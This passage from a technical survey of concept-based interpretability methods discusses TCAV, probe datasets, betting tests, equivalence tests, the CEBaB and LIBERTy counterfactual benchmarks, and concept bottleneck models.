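"Car" scores 1 in almost every run, so it passes even this test. Its vector raises the bicycle score more reliably than a random direction, but only because the photographs of cars contain so many bicycles. The random sets have no systematic excess of bicycles, so comparing with them can't reveal the confounding. A more informative comparison would be a set of photographs without cars, 90% of them showing bicycles, which would also score 1.

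Kim and colleagues also describe relative TCAV, which trains the vector on two chosen sets of examples instead of concept examples and random ones. If both sets are bicycle photographs, one with cars and the other without, the vector in the earlier two-axis example is (1, 0), the true direction for "car". This removes the confounding by bicycles, but not any other difference between the sets.

The correct vector still does not guarantee a stable score. Moving along (1, 0) has no effect on the bicycle score, but small errors in the estimated vector tilt it slightly towards or away from bicycles. TCAV can then be 1 in one run and 0 in the next. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) show in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that this can persist however many random examples each run uses. The variance of the vector is inversely proportional to the number of examples, but sensitivities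 close to zero keep changing sign. In their experiments with images, text and tables, the variance of TCAV often levelled off as the number of examples increased. They recommend averaging many runs with a modest number of examples in each.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, question that advice. They replace the yes-or-no count of positive sensitivities with a smooth function:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(\alpha S)\right]$$

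$S$ is the sensitivity, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\alpha$ controls how closely the function resembles a sharp step. A sensitivity of zero now counts as 0.5, whereas ordinary TCAV counts it as 0, the same as a negative sensitivity. They show that, if the scores are normally distributed, a single vector trained on all the examples can match the mean of repeated runs with no larger variance. This makes weak and neutral concepts easier to judge, but a vector that points partly at bicycles gives a stable wrong answer with either method.

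### Changing the data that define the concept

The photographs that define a concept are a choice, and one can make it differently while leaving the model alone. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one scene classifier with two labelled collections of images, ADE20k and Pascal. They call such a collection a probe dataset. They tried three methods, and the explanations changed substantially with each:

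- **Regression on concept labels.** With ADE20k, the main concepts for the class "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. The explanation for "corn field" included dogs with Pascal but not with ADE20k.
- **Naming neurons.** NetDissect names a neuron after a concept that strongly activates it. Of 123 neurons, 60 had very different names in the two collections. One was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.
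- **Concept vectors.** For 32 concepts, the vectors from the two collections were on average about 85 degrees apart, which is close to a right angle. (The mean cosine similarity is 0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in its table.)

The vectors nevertheless detected their concepts well. On average, a vector ranked a random image with the concept above one without it 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. High accuracy on the training collection therefore gives little assurance that a vector points in the right direction.

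These differences don't prove confounding, because the two collections also differ in style and in how common each concept is. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Two vectors can also point in different directions and still have the same effect on the class score, so the final scores are worth comparing too.

The check is more informative if the collections differ in a known correlation. For the bicycle classifier, ConExp for "car" is 0.64 when the correlation between cars and bicycles is 0.8, 0.24 when it is 0.3, and 0 when it is 0. The classifier is the same each time, so a score that changes with the correlation is probably measuring bicycles. A true effect can also vary between collections, for example if cars matter only in dim scenes, but there is no particular reason for it to follow the correlation with bicycles. If the score stays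 the same, the concept may still be confounded with something that accompanies it in every collection.

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. This makes sense for describing how the model behaves on familiar images. But isolating the effect of cars requires enough photographs in which cars and bicycles appear separately, and the training data may contain few of them.

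Some concepts are also too hard to detect for their vectors to be trusted. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained concept classifiers on features from a standard image network and compared them with the scene classifier. The median score, on a precision measure adjusted for how rare each category is, was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. One method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all harder to detect than the bathroom itself. A probe for such a concept may well rely on the surrounding scene, so its vector would partly represent "bathroom".

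### Testing by betting

Shuffling within groups works for one yes-or-no confounder, but with 20 concepts most groups would be too small. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) develops tests for this situation. An encoder turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the model computes its output $\hat{Y}$ from that vector. Each concept $j$ also has a vector in the same space, which a model trained on both images and text can produce from a word such as "car". The projection of the image's vector onto the concept's vector, $Z_j$, measures how much of the concept the image contains.

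They define three null hypotheses:

| Null hypothesis | Definition | Meaning for "car" |
|---|---|---|
| Global | $\hat{Y} \perp Z_j$ | Across all photographs, the amount of car tells us nothing about the output |
| Global conditional | $\hat{Y} \perp Z_j \mid Z_{-j}$ | It tells us nothing once we know the amounts of all the other concepts |
| Local conditional | $\hat{Y}_{S \cup \{j\}} \overset{d}{=} \hat{Y}_S$ | Among images that match one photograph on the concepts in $S$, also matching its amount of car leaves the distribution of outputs the same |

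In the bicycle example, the global null is false because cars are associated with high outputs. The global conditional null is true if "bicycle" is among the other concepts. For a photograph with a car and a bicycle, the local null is true if $S$ contains "bicycle", since every matching image has an output of 0.9. It is false if $S$ is empty, because images with a car have higher outputs on average than images in general.

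Each test is a series of bets against the null. The bettor starts with a wealth of $K_0 = 1$, and each bet changes it:

$$K_t = K_{t-1}\,(1 + v_t \kappa_t)$$

Here $v_t$ is the share of the wealth at stake, chosen before seeing the next data, and $\kappa_t$ is the payoff, between −1 and 1. If the null is true, the expected payoff is zero regardless of past outcomes, so no betting strategy can increase the expected wealth. The probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is therefore at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the test rejects the null when the wealth reaches 20.

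Suppose the bettor always stakes half the wealth. If every payoff were 0.4, the wealth would grow by 20% per bet and pass 20 at the 17th bet. With payoffs of 0.1, it would take 62 bets. Real payoffs vary, but stronger dependence generally leads to faster rejection, and Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by the speed of rejection. The error guarantee holds after every bet, so one may stop at the first rejection or collect more data after an inconclusive result. Doing this with an ordinary p-value would produce too many false positives.

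The payoffs come from comparing real data with data in which the null has been made true. For the global test:

1. Take two new photographs, say one with a car and an output of 0.9, and one without a car and an output of 0.1.
2. Swap their car values, so that the car now goes with 0.1 and its absence with 0.9.
3. Use earlier photographs to judge which version looks more typical of the real data.
4. Pay the bettor if the real version looks more typical, and charge the bettor if the swapped one does.

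If cars and outputs are independent, the swapped version is just as likely as the real one, and the game is fair. In the bicycle example, the bettor soon learns that cars accompany high outputs and starts to win.

The global conditional test replaces the car value with a random draw based on the photograph's other concepts. For a photograph with a bicycle, the draw would give "car" 90% of the time. The output is 0.9 either way, so the real and replaced values look equally typical, and the bettor has no advantage. But if "bicycle" isn't on the list, the draw gives "car" only half the time, the bettor wins, and the test rejects the null. A poor estimate of how the concepts occur together could also produce false rejections.

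The local test draws two sets of encodings and compares the model's outputs on them, without editing the photograph. Both sets must match the photograph on the concepts in $S$, and one must also match it on $j$. Like the conditional version of Shapley values, the test measures what we can learn about the output from a concept, which may include the effects of other concepts.

Testing many concepts makes false positives more likely. Teneggi and Sulam control the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejected null hypotheses that are true. With $m$ concepts, the $k$th rejection requires a wealth of $m/(k\alpha)$. For 20 concepts and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 400 for the first rejection, 200 for the second and 20 for the last. The guarantee holds even if the concepts are correlated.

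### What the betting tests found

Teneggi and Sulam first used simulated data with known dependences. All three tests kept false positives within the 5% limit and rejected stronger dependences sooner. But one version of the conditional test, which used a linear measure of similarity, failed to reject the null however strong the dependence was. With a more flexible measure, the test detected the dependence.

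They then trained a network to count coloured digits in a picture. The number of red threes depended on the numbers of orange threes and green fives, but not on blue twos or purple sevens. The global test correctly treated the unrelated digits as unimportant for the predicted number of red threes. The conditional test also needed enough data, because it ranked blue twos above green fives when it had only 100 samples.

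For individual pictures, the local test found green fives important when there were orange threes and unimportant when there were none, which matches how the pictures were generated. Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that matter to a prediction, highlighted only the red threes. Teneggi and Sulam see this as a limitation of Grad-CAM, but the network counted digits with over 99% accuracy, so adding a green five to a finished picture would presumably not change the network's count of red threes. The test correctly detected a statistical dependence, but Grad-CAM may better reflect what the network uses.

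The same caution applies to a rejection of the global conditional null. The output can depend on "car", given all the other listed concepts, because "car" is associated with something that isn't on the list.

The tests on real images used eight models trained on images and text:

- **Animals.** For each of ten species, the team tested ten attributes that the species has and ten that it lacks. They counted each method's top ten as important and compared them with the attributes the species has. The F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, was 0.65 for the global test, 0.57 for the conditional test and 0.53 for a linear concept model. Picking ten attributes at random would score 0.50 on average, so only the global test was clearly better than guessing.
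- **Birds.** The local test scored 0.93 when it conditioned on one or two other concepts and 0.88 with four. It used human labels for the concepts, and the team had chosen present attributes that are especially typical of each bird's species.
- **Everyday objects.** There were no concept labels to check against. The models' rankings of concepts agreed moderately, with average rank correlations of 0.51 for the global test and 0.54 for the conditional one.

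The model may not use every attribute that an animal has, so even a perfect F1 score would not have shown that the tests identify causes of the output.

Every conditional test also depends on assumptions. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) cites Shah and Peters's theorem that, with continuous data, a test can't detect any dependence more than 5% of the time if it keeps its false-positive rate at 5% for every possible form of conditional independence. Teneggi and Sulam avoid this by assuming they can sample a concept's values given the other concepts. The 2026 paper instead assumes that regressions can predict both the response and a unit's activation from the rest of the layer. It then tests whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated.

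This test can miss effects that cancel out. In the earlier example, the output is 1 if exactly one of two coins lands heads. The errors for one coin are positively correlated with the output when the other coin shows tails and negatively correlated when it shows heads. These correlations average to zero, so the test has no power to detect the coin's effect.

The paper also offers a way to test redundant units. It groups units with similar activations into a tree, tests the whole layer first, and tests smaller groups only when the group containing them is significant. In a layer of 500 units, the p-value must be at most 0.05 for the whole layer and 0.0001 for a single unit. If two units carry the same information, neither adds anything to the other, but the test can still detect them as a pair. The response in these tests is the true measurement, such as the activity of a stretch of DNA, so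 a significant result for a unit shows that it carries information about the world. The paper uses a separate score, which traces the output back through the network, to find units that the model relies on.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

A test can fail to reject a zero effect even when the effect isn't zero, because there is too little data or because the test can't detect that kind of effect, as with the linear measure above.

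To support a claim of no effect, researchers first decide which effects would be too small to matter. Suppose a change of less than 0.05 in a hiring score, in either direction, would make no practical difference. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out effects of 0.05 or more in either direction. Testing each direction at the 5% level is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors) lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05.

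| Estimate | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.023 to 0.043 | The data support a negligible effect |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.072 to 0.092 | Nothing is settled |
| 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.022 to 0.038 | There is an effect, but it is negligible |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.067 to 0.133 | The effect is large enough to matter |

In an ordinary significance test, the first two rows would not be significant, although only the first supports a negligible effect. The third row would be significant, even though its effect is too small to matter.

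Researchers should base the margin on how the score will be used and fix it before seeing the results. Otherwise, it is tempting to choose 0.10 after seeing the interval in the second row.

Equivalence tests can need a lot of data. If the individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.4, it takes 64 pairs of original and edited inputs to get a standard error of 0.05, and 400 pairs to get 0.02. Even with 400 pairs and a true average effect of zero, the interval would fit inside the margin only about 61% of the time. Raising this to 90% would take about 700 pairs.

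A negligible average effect also doesn't show that the model doesn't use the concept. With a standard deviation of 0.4, many individual effects must be large, unless the variation comes from faulty edits. To test a claim about individual inputs, one can count how many have effects larger than the margin. If none of 300 randomly chosen inputs has an effect larger than 0.05 in either direction, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all such inputs do.

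These intervals account only for sampling error. If nearly all the edits fail, even a large effect will produce an estimate close to zero, and with enough data that estimate will pass the equivalence test. The raw score for rowing would pass too, because its ConExp is zero, even though the true effect is 0.10. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classifies such errors as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, which more data cannot fix.

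## How the methods do where the true effect is known

Controls can show that a method has failed, but not how far its scores usually are from the true effects. To measure that, researchers need a benchmark that pairs inputs with reference counterfactuals. They can then compute the effects on a model and compare them with each method's estimates. The two main benchmarks of this kind both use text, and their results differ on which methods work best.

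### Restaurant reviews edited by people

CEBaB came first, in 2022. Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each edit was meant to make one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned and leave everything else unchanged. The originals and edits total 15,089 texts. For 99% of the edits, a majority of five readers agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

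Readers also gave each text a star rating, so one can compare the effects on their ratings with the effects on a model's predictions. Changing the food from negative to positive raised the readers' ratings by 1.84 stars on average and the predictions of a fine-tuned BERT model by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42, so the model gave service more weight than the readers did.

To score an explanation method, Abraham and colleagues compare its estimate $m$ of an individual effect with the reference effect $e$. They use three distances between the two vectors:

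$$\lVert e - m \rVert, \qquad 1 - \frac{e \cdot m}{\lVert e \rVert\,\lVert m \rVert}, \qquad \big|\,\lVert e \rVert - \lVert m \rVert\,\big|$$

The first is the ordinary (L2) distance, the second is cosine distance, which compares only directions, and the third compares only sizes. Later work averages the three into a single error distance, where 0 is perfect. Suppose the true effect on three classes is (−0.4, 0.1, 0.3). An estimate with the right direction but half the size has an error distance of 0.17, while one with the right size but the opposite direction has an error distance of 1.01.

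The cosine distance is a poor measure for concepts with no effect. When the true effect and the estimate are both tiny, their directions are mostly noise, and the cosine distance averages about 1. The error distance is then about 0.33, even though the estimate is almost exactly right.

For BERT with five star ratings, the three distances average out as follows:

| Method | Error distance on CEBaB |
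|---|---|
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.62 |
| Regression on predicted concept labels | 0.64 |
| INLP (erasure) | 0.71 |
| Observational difference (ConExp) | 0.72 |
| CausaLM | 0.77 |
| TCAV | 0.87 |
| Difference between two random probability vectors | 0.87 |
| ConceptSHAP (Shapley values for concept vectors) | 0.97 |

The matching method was meant as a simple baseline, yet it beat or roughly equalled every other method. The comparison was uneven, however, because TCAV and ConceptSHAP receive no information about whether the food is supposed to get better or worse, and so can't give the right direction for both changes. Their results show that they don't predict individual effects, which they weren't quite designed to do.

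A year later, Gat and colleagues had a language model rewrite the same reviews. Averaged over five explained models, ChatGPT's rewrites had an error distance of 0.32, compared with 0.58 for matching on predicted labels and 0.66 for picking a random review with the required concept value.

### LIBERTy: texts from a known causal model

Nobody knows what a diner would really have written if the waiter had been friendly, so a crowdworker's edit is itself only an estimate of the counterfactual. To avoid this problem, Toker and colleagues wrote the data-generating process themselves. Their benchmark, LIBERTy, appeared in January 2026 and has three datasets:

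- **Nurse interviews.** A nurse talks to someone from human resources, and the model predicts whether the nurse will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence at work. The concepts are gender, age, race, years in nursing, licence, department and seniority.
- **Symptom posts.** A patient describes symptoms on a medical forum, and the model chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. Here the label causes the concepts, because the disease determines the symptoms.
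- **CVs.** The model grades an applicant's personal statement on a three-step scale. Gender and race affect the true grade only through education and the things that education influences.

Every concept has an equation. In the CV data, education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate):

$$E = \min\big(3, \max(0, \mathrm{round}(0.4\,(R + A + G) + \varepsilon_E))\big)$$

$R$, $A$ and $G$ are numerical codes for race, age group and gender, and $\varepsilon_E$ is noise. For a woman ($G = 0$) with $R = 1$, $A = 1$ and noise of 0.4, the sum is 1.2, which rounds to a bachelor's degree. If she were a man ($G = 1$) with the same noise, the sum would be 1.6, which rounds to a master's degree. With noise of 0.2, the sums would be 1.0 and 1.4, which both round to a bachelor's degree, so gender would make no difference. We can tell these two cases apart here because the noise is recorded, which it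 isn't in real data.

To make a pair of texts, they proceed as follows:

1. Draw values for all the concepts from the equations and store the noise.
2. Have GPT-4o write a text from these values, together with a persona (such as the person's motivation or hobbies) and a narrative template. GPT-4o always picks the likeliest next word, so its wording involves no random choice.
3. Set one concept to a new value and recompute every concept downstream of it with the same noise.
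4. Have GPT-4o write a new text from the new values, with the same persona and template.

The result is 3,247 pairs of texts, each a little over 300 words long. For this artificial process, the difference between a model's outputs on the two texts in a pair is exactly the individual total effect.

Human annotators found 94% of the concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the CVs. A value that GPT-4o leaves out can't influence the explained model, so some effects in the CV data may be close to zero because of these omissions and not because of the model.

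### How the methods scored

Besides error distance, Toker and colleagues measure order-faithfulness for individual effects. They take two concept changes for the same text, such as a higher degree and a different gender, and subtract one true effect from the other. They do the same with the method's two estimates, then compute the share of classes for which the two differences have the same sign. If the true difference is (−0.4, 0.1, 0.3) and the estimated one is (−0.2, −0.1, 0.3), the signs agree for two of the three classes. The final score is the average share over many texts and pairs of changes, and a perfect score is 1.

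These are the averages over five explained models and three datasets, except for LEACE:

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, embedding trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, similar predicted probabilities for all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, same predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence embedding | 0.49 | 0.65 |
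| Matching, general language-model embedding | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (symptom posts and three models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Guessing the signs at random would give an order-faithfulness of 0.5, so rewriting and LEACE ordered the effects no better than chance. LIBERTy has no random baseline for error distance. On CEBaB, random vectors scored between 0.76 and 0.80 for classifiers with three classes, and LIBERTy also uses three classes. Those scores are only a rough guide for LIBERTy, because error distance also depends on how large the true effects are. Picking a random text with the right concept value would be a stronger baseline. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the 0.49 for general sentence embeddings reflects skill.

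Some of the rewriting scores are lower than random guessing would give. For Llama-3.1 on the symptom posts, order-faithfulness was 0.10. Ties might explain this. If the model's output is identical on two rewritten texts, the estimated difference is zero, so its sign can't match that of a nonzero true difference.

How much fine-tuned matching outperforms the other methods depends heavily on which model it explains. Its embedding comes from a DeBERTa model trained to predict the label. When the explained model was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, the error distance was 0.16. It was 0.48 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.52 for the next-best method, and 0.41 for Llama-3.1, compared with 0.42 for the general embeddings. For a large language model that was never trained on the task, the advantage is likely to be small at best.

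Matching on an embedding trained on the label could push the estimated effects towards zero, but this can't have happened much for DeBERTa. In the nurse interviews, the error distance was 0.11, while estimates near zero would have given a distance of about 0.3 or more, given the size of the effects. It is unclear how the method avoids the problem, and the result needs replication.

The LEACE result is weak evidence about erasure. On the same posts and models, rewriting scored 0.59 and 0.47, so the two methods were closer than they appear in the table. The paper's appendix also describes fitting the eraser to final-layer activations and then applying it at the embedding layer. If that description is accurate, the eraser probably removed directions unrelated to the concept.

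Toker and colleagues also tested whether the methods rank whole concepts correctly. Fine-tuned matching put 84% of concept pairs in the right order, rewriting 62%, and ConceptSHAP with TCAV's concept vectors 41%. A random ranking of seven concepts gets half the pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. ConceptSHAP's 41% is an average over nine rankings and is compatible with chance.

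Even the better methods can miss a concept that an auditor is looking for. Work experience, education and race had the largest effects on GPT-4o's CV grades, but fine-tuned matching placed age in the top three instead of race, and rewriting placed socioeconomic status there instead.

### Why the ranking reversed

Rewriting clearly beat matching on CEBaB but lost to it on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues attribute this to the reference texts. CEBaB's crowdworkers changed only what they had to, as a language model does when asked to change one concept. On this view, a good score on CEBaB partly reflects how well a language model imitates human editing. LIBERTy's reference texts follow equations that the rewriting model was not given, whereas matched texts come from the same process as the reference texts.

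This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. If the main difficulty were guessing how mediators respond, rewriting should do best where there are few mediators. In the symptom posts, only two of the seven symptoms, light sensitivity and nasal congestion, influence another symptom (headache). Yet rewriting did worst on these posts, with an error distance of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36. Two of the matching methods also try to hold mediators fixed, but they did much better than rewriting.

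The choice of prompt doesn't explain the gap either. On the CVs, Toker and colleagues compared four ways of asking Gemini-1.5-Pro for a rewrite. They report that the prompt naming both confounders and mediators worked best, and they used it everywhere else, but it ranked third on error distance in their own figures, at 0.57. The prompt that listed all the concepts ranked first, at 0.54, which is still far behind fine-tuned matching.

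Faulty rewrites are another possibility. Adding dizziness to a forum post is an easy edit that we would expect to move a classifier towards migraine. The human annotators checked GPT-4o's texts but not Gemini's rewrites, so we don't know how many rewrites were faulty.

The two benchmarks also disagree about fine-tuned matching. Toker and colleagues describe their comparison of matching methods as in line with earlier results. But when Gat and colleagues matched reviews with an embedding trained on star ratings, the error distance was 0.66, the same as for a random match. The best method on LIBERTy was therefore among the worst on CEBaB. (The two studies fine-tuned different encoders, which may account for part of this.)

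Which benchmark is more relevant depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know what happens when someone changes the name on a finished CV is asking about an edit, as in CEBaB. LIBERTy is closer to the question of how the same person would have fared with a different gender from birth, since the whole CV might have been different.

### What the models use and what the data contain

Because LIBERTy's equations also generate the true label, one can check whether a model relies on a concept as much as the label does. For each text and concept change, Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, then average over texts and changes. The resulting sensitivity is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if all the probability always moves from one class to another. They compute the true effect on the label by simulation. For the nurse interviews:

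| Concept | True effect | Qwen-2.5 | DeBERTa | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.271 | 1.314 | 1.192 | 0.594 | 0.227 |
| Department | 1.232 | 1.308 | 0.595 | 1.203 | 0.227 |
| Age | 1.154 | 1.045 | 0.758 | 0.300 | 0.226 |
| Race | 0.484 | 0.691 | 0.350 | 0.724 | 0.224 |

When Qwen-2.5 and DeBERTa were both fine-tuned on the simulated data, Qwen-2.5 came close to the true effects, while DeBERTa relied on department only about half as much as it should have. On the CVs, however, DeBERTa's sensitivities were closer to the truth than Qwen-2.5's (an average gap of 0.18 against 0.22), and Qwen-2.5 graded only 49% of them correctly.

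GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 received only a description of the task. Toker and colleagues conjecture that the models' low sensitivity to gender, age and race comes from post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training. The results support this only in part. Llama-3.1 was equally insensitive to everything, including the department, so it may simply have been bad at the task. GPT-4o also reacted weakly to the nurse's licence (0.279) and years in nursing (0.256), which aren't demographic in the same sense. And neither model could learn from the description that gender matters so much in this invented world.

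The figure for race fits the conjecture least well, because GPT-4o's sensitivity was higher than both the true effect and any other model's sensitivity. A possible reason is in the equations, where each racial group has a number from 0 to 3. Each step up lowers the level of violence by 0.2 directly. It also raises the department code by 0.4, and each unit of that code raises the level of violence by 0.5, so this path adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Before rounding, the two effects cancel, leaving only smaller effects through licence and seniority. A model that reacts to the department but ignores race would miss the direct effect, so its output could change more with race than the true label does.

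The same goes for gender. In one of the paper's examples, changing a nurse from male to female also moves the nurse from the psychiatric department to intensive care, so GPT-4o's 0.594 for gender may come largely from the department. We would need to measure direct effects to find out whether GPT-4o uses gender itself, and the sensitivity analysis doesn't measure them.

### Changes that have nothing to do with the concept

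GPT-4o writes each counterfactual text from scratch, so it also changes details it wasn't asked to change. In an example from the CV data, it was asked to change only the applicant's socioeconomic status, from low to medium, but the new statement also adds that the applicant led teams and increased client engagement. If a model gives this applicant a higher grade, the added leadership experience may be the reason.

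Such accidents tend to cancel in an average effect, but not in the sensitivity score, which adds up absolute changes. If rewording moves 0.1 of probability from one class to another, in either direction, a concept the model doesn't use gets a sensitivity of 0.2. Llama-3.1 scored between 0.208 and 0.227 on all seven concepts in the nurse interviews, about what one would expect if it had responded only to the rewording.

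Toker and colleagues don't estimate how large this noise is. Repeating the generation wouldn't reveal it, since the same instructions are meant to produce the same text every time. Each model's lowest score gives a rough upper limit on the noise. T5, another fine-tuned model, had a sensitivity of only 0.066 to volunteering in the CVs, so the noise must be small there. GPT-4o's lowest score in any dataset was 0.208, for gender in the CVs. We can't tell from that score whether GPT-4o uses an applicant's gender a little or not at all.

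The noise also limits the scores of the explanation methods. Error distance and order-faithfulness both rely on individual effects, and no method can predict exactly how GPT-4o will reword a text. The best achievable error distance is therefore above 0, and the best achievable order-faithfulness is below 1, both by an unknown amount. The noise affects the ranking of whole concepts less, because the ranking averages the effects before taking absolute values.

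Abraham and colleagues did examine this kind of variation in CEBaB, which contains 176 pairs of edits made to the same review with the same goal. In most pairs, the readers' final ratings of the two versions differed by no more than one star. But a one-star difference is larger than the average effect of changing the noise level from negative to positive, which raised ratings by only 0.72 stars. A single pair of texts is therefore weak evidence about the effect of one of the weaker concepts.

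A dummy concept would be a simple way to measure the noise in LIBERTy. One could give each applicant a favourite colour, have GPT-4o mention it, and change it like any other concept. This would also fill a more serious gap, since every concept in both benchmarks either influences the label or results from it. The benchmarks measure how well methods estimate and order effects, but they don't directly test whether a method returns zero when it should.

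### Newer models and other benchmarks

LIBERTy explains models that are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 date from 2024, and DeBERTa and T5 are older. We can't draw definite conclusions from these models' sensitivities to gender or race about newer ones. The ranking of the methods might carry over better, but fine-tuned matching leads only slightly on GPT-4o, which is a reason for doubt. Running the benchmark on a newer model would be fairly easy, since the pairs of texts already exist and one only needs the model's outputs on them.

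Other benchmarks don't settle whether rewriting works well. Gat and colleagues also built a dataset about people's stances on topics such as abortion, for which GPT-4 wrote the counterfactuals, and again found that rewriting did well. But when a language model also writes the reference texts, we would expect rewriting to do well even if the rewrites were poor counterfactuals.

*Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) covers concepts that an algorithm discovers by itself in image models. It tests how well a simple linear model can reproduce the explained model's outputs from these concepts. It also checks that explanations built from random concepts score worse, a requirement that earlier measures of this kind failed to meet. However, the test does not estimate the concepts' effects. In the bicycle example, "car" would help to reproduce the classifier's outputs because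 cars and bicycles appear together, even though the classifier ignores cars.

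## Models that predict through named concepts

The methods so far look for concepts in models whose designers never specified any. A concept bottleneck model instead computes its output from a list of named concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build such a model in two parts. A concept predictor turns a bird photograph into numbers, such as 0.97 for "black wings", and a label predictor, often a single linear layer, predicts the species from these numbers. Changing the number for "black wings" and rerunning the label predictor shows how much the predicted wing colour matters.

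This gives the exact effect of the predicted concept. As Koh and colleagues emphasise, it doesn't show what would happen if the concept itself changed. Suppose a bottleneck model for recognising bicycles gives the concept "car" a weight of 0.3. A car detector that actually responds to bicycles would still be right for 90% of the photographs in the bicycle example. Changing the detector's value from 1 to 0 lowers the model's output by 0.3, but editing the car out of the photograph changes nothing, because the detector still responds to the bicycle.

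### What the concept predictors respond to

High concept accuracy can't rule this out if the test photographs contain the same correlations as the training photographs. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) checked more directly in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* by blacking out parts of birds in photographs. Covering the body part that a concept describes changed the concept's predicted value by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one photograph, the predicted tail colour stayed the same when they covered the tail. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that saliency maps for "wing" highlighted the whole bird, although the paper warns that such maps may not suit bottleneck models.

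The usual labels for these photographs make the problem more likely. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, so a predictor can get the tail colour right by recognising the species from its head.

Concept predictors rely more on the relevant part of a picture when concepts vary independently. Raman and colleagues also used pictures of squares and triangles in which the shapes varied independently. Covering the relevant shape changed the prediction by 0.500, while covering another changed it by 0.052. Changes outside the relevant region could still reverse a prediction if they were designed to fool the predictor and their size was unlimited, but such changes can produce pictures unlike any the predictor would receive in practice. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024)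 also reports that predictors trained with concept labels on pictures of playing cards relied on the expected cards.

A concept's number can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which researchers call leakage. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that bottlenecks trained on random words still predict labels much better than chance. If a number called "teapot" helps to identify birds, it must encode something other than teapots. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), leakage harms a model's use of concepts far more than its detection of them, so a model can detect its concepts almost perfectly and still predict the label poorly.

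### Using the label to correct the concepts

In *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) try to remove one source of error, a hidden influence on both the photograph and its concept labels. For example, green light in a forest tints the photograph and may lead an annotator to label a bird's back as green.

In their causal graph, the species $y$ determines the bird's real concepts $d$, apart from some random variation. A hidden confounder $u$, such as the light, affects both the annotated concepts $c$ and the photograph $x$:

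$$d = f_1(y) + \varepsilon_d, \qquad c = d + h(u), \qquad x = f_2(u, d) + f_3(y) + \varepsilon_x$$

The term $f_3(y)$ lets the species affect the photograph in ways that no listed concept captures, so the list of concepts may be incomplete. The graph also assumes that $u$ is independent of $y$.

To look for signs of such a confounder, they predicted each of 312 annotated concepts from the photograph and, separately, from the species alone. The photograph gave the better prediction for 112 concepts. Those with the largest gaps included green, pink and purple backs, which suggests that the lighting or surroundings had affected the annotations. But differences between birds of the same species could also produce such gaps. If males have green backs and females do not, the photograph will predict a green back better than the species does, even with perfect annotations.

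Their correction borrows a method from economics. In the earlier job-training example, motivated people were more likely both to enrol and to find work. Suppose a lottery decides who is offered a place. The lottery affects enrolment but is unrelated to motivation, so economists can use it as an instrument. They first predict enrolment from the lottery, then employment from the predicted enrolment, which no longer reflects motivation.

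Bahadori and Heckerman use the species as the instrument:

1. Replace each concept label with its average for the species.
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the photograph, along with its uncertainty.
3. Train a label predictor on concept values drawn from the network's predictions.
4. Explain a photograph by how far each predicted concept lies above or below its average over all photographs.

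Step 1 removes the confounder because

$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid y] = f_1(y) + \mathbb{E}[h(u)] + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_d]$$

and the last two terms are the same for every species. For several photographs in which the back was not visible, including some of ivory gulls, annotators' answers amounted to 0.5 for "green back". The average for ivory gulls is 0.06, and the corrected model predicted 0.08.

An instrument normally has to affect the outcome only through the treatment. The species doesn't, since it also affects the photograph directly through $f_3$. Bahadori and Heckerman deal with this by attributing to the concepts as much of the connection between photograph and species as the concepts can explain.

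In simulations with 100 concepts, an ordinary bottleneck's estimates stayed biased no matter how much data it had. The correction brought the estimates closer to the true concepts. With enough data, it recovered the concepts perfectly when the confounder and the label affected separate directions. However, the simulations favour the method because they make the confounder independent of the label and define the true concept as only the part that the label determines.

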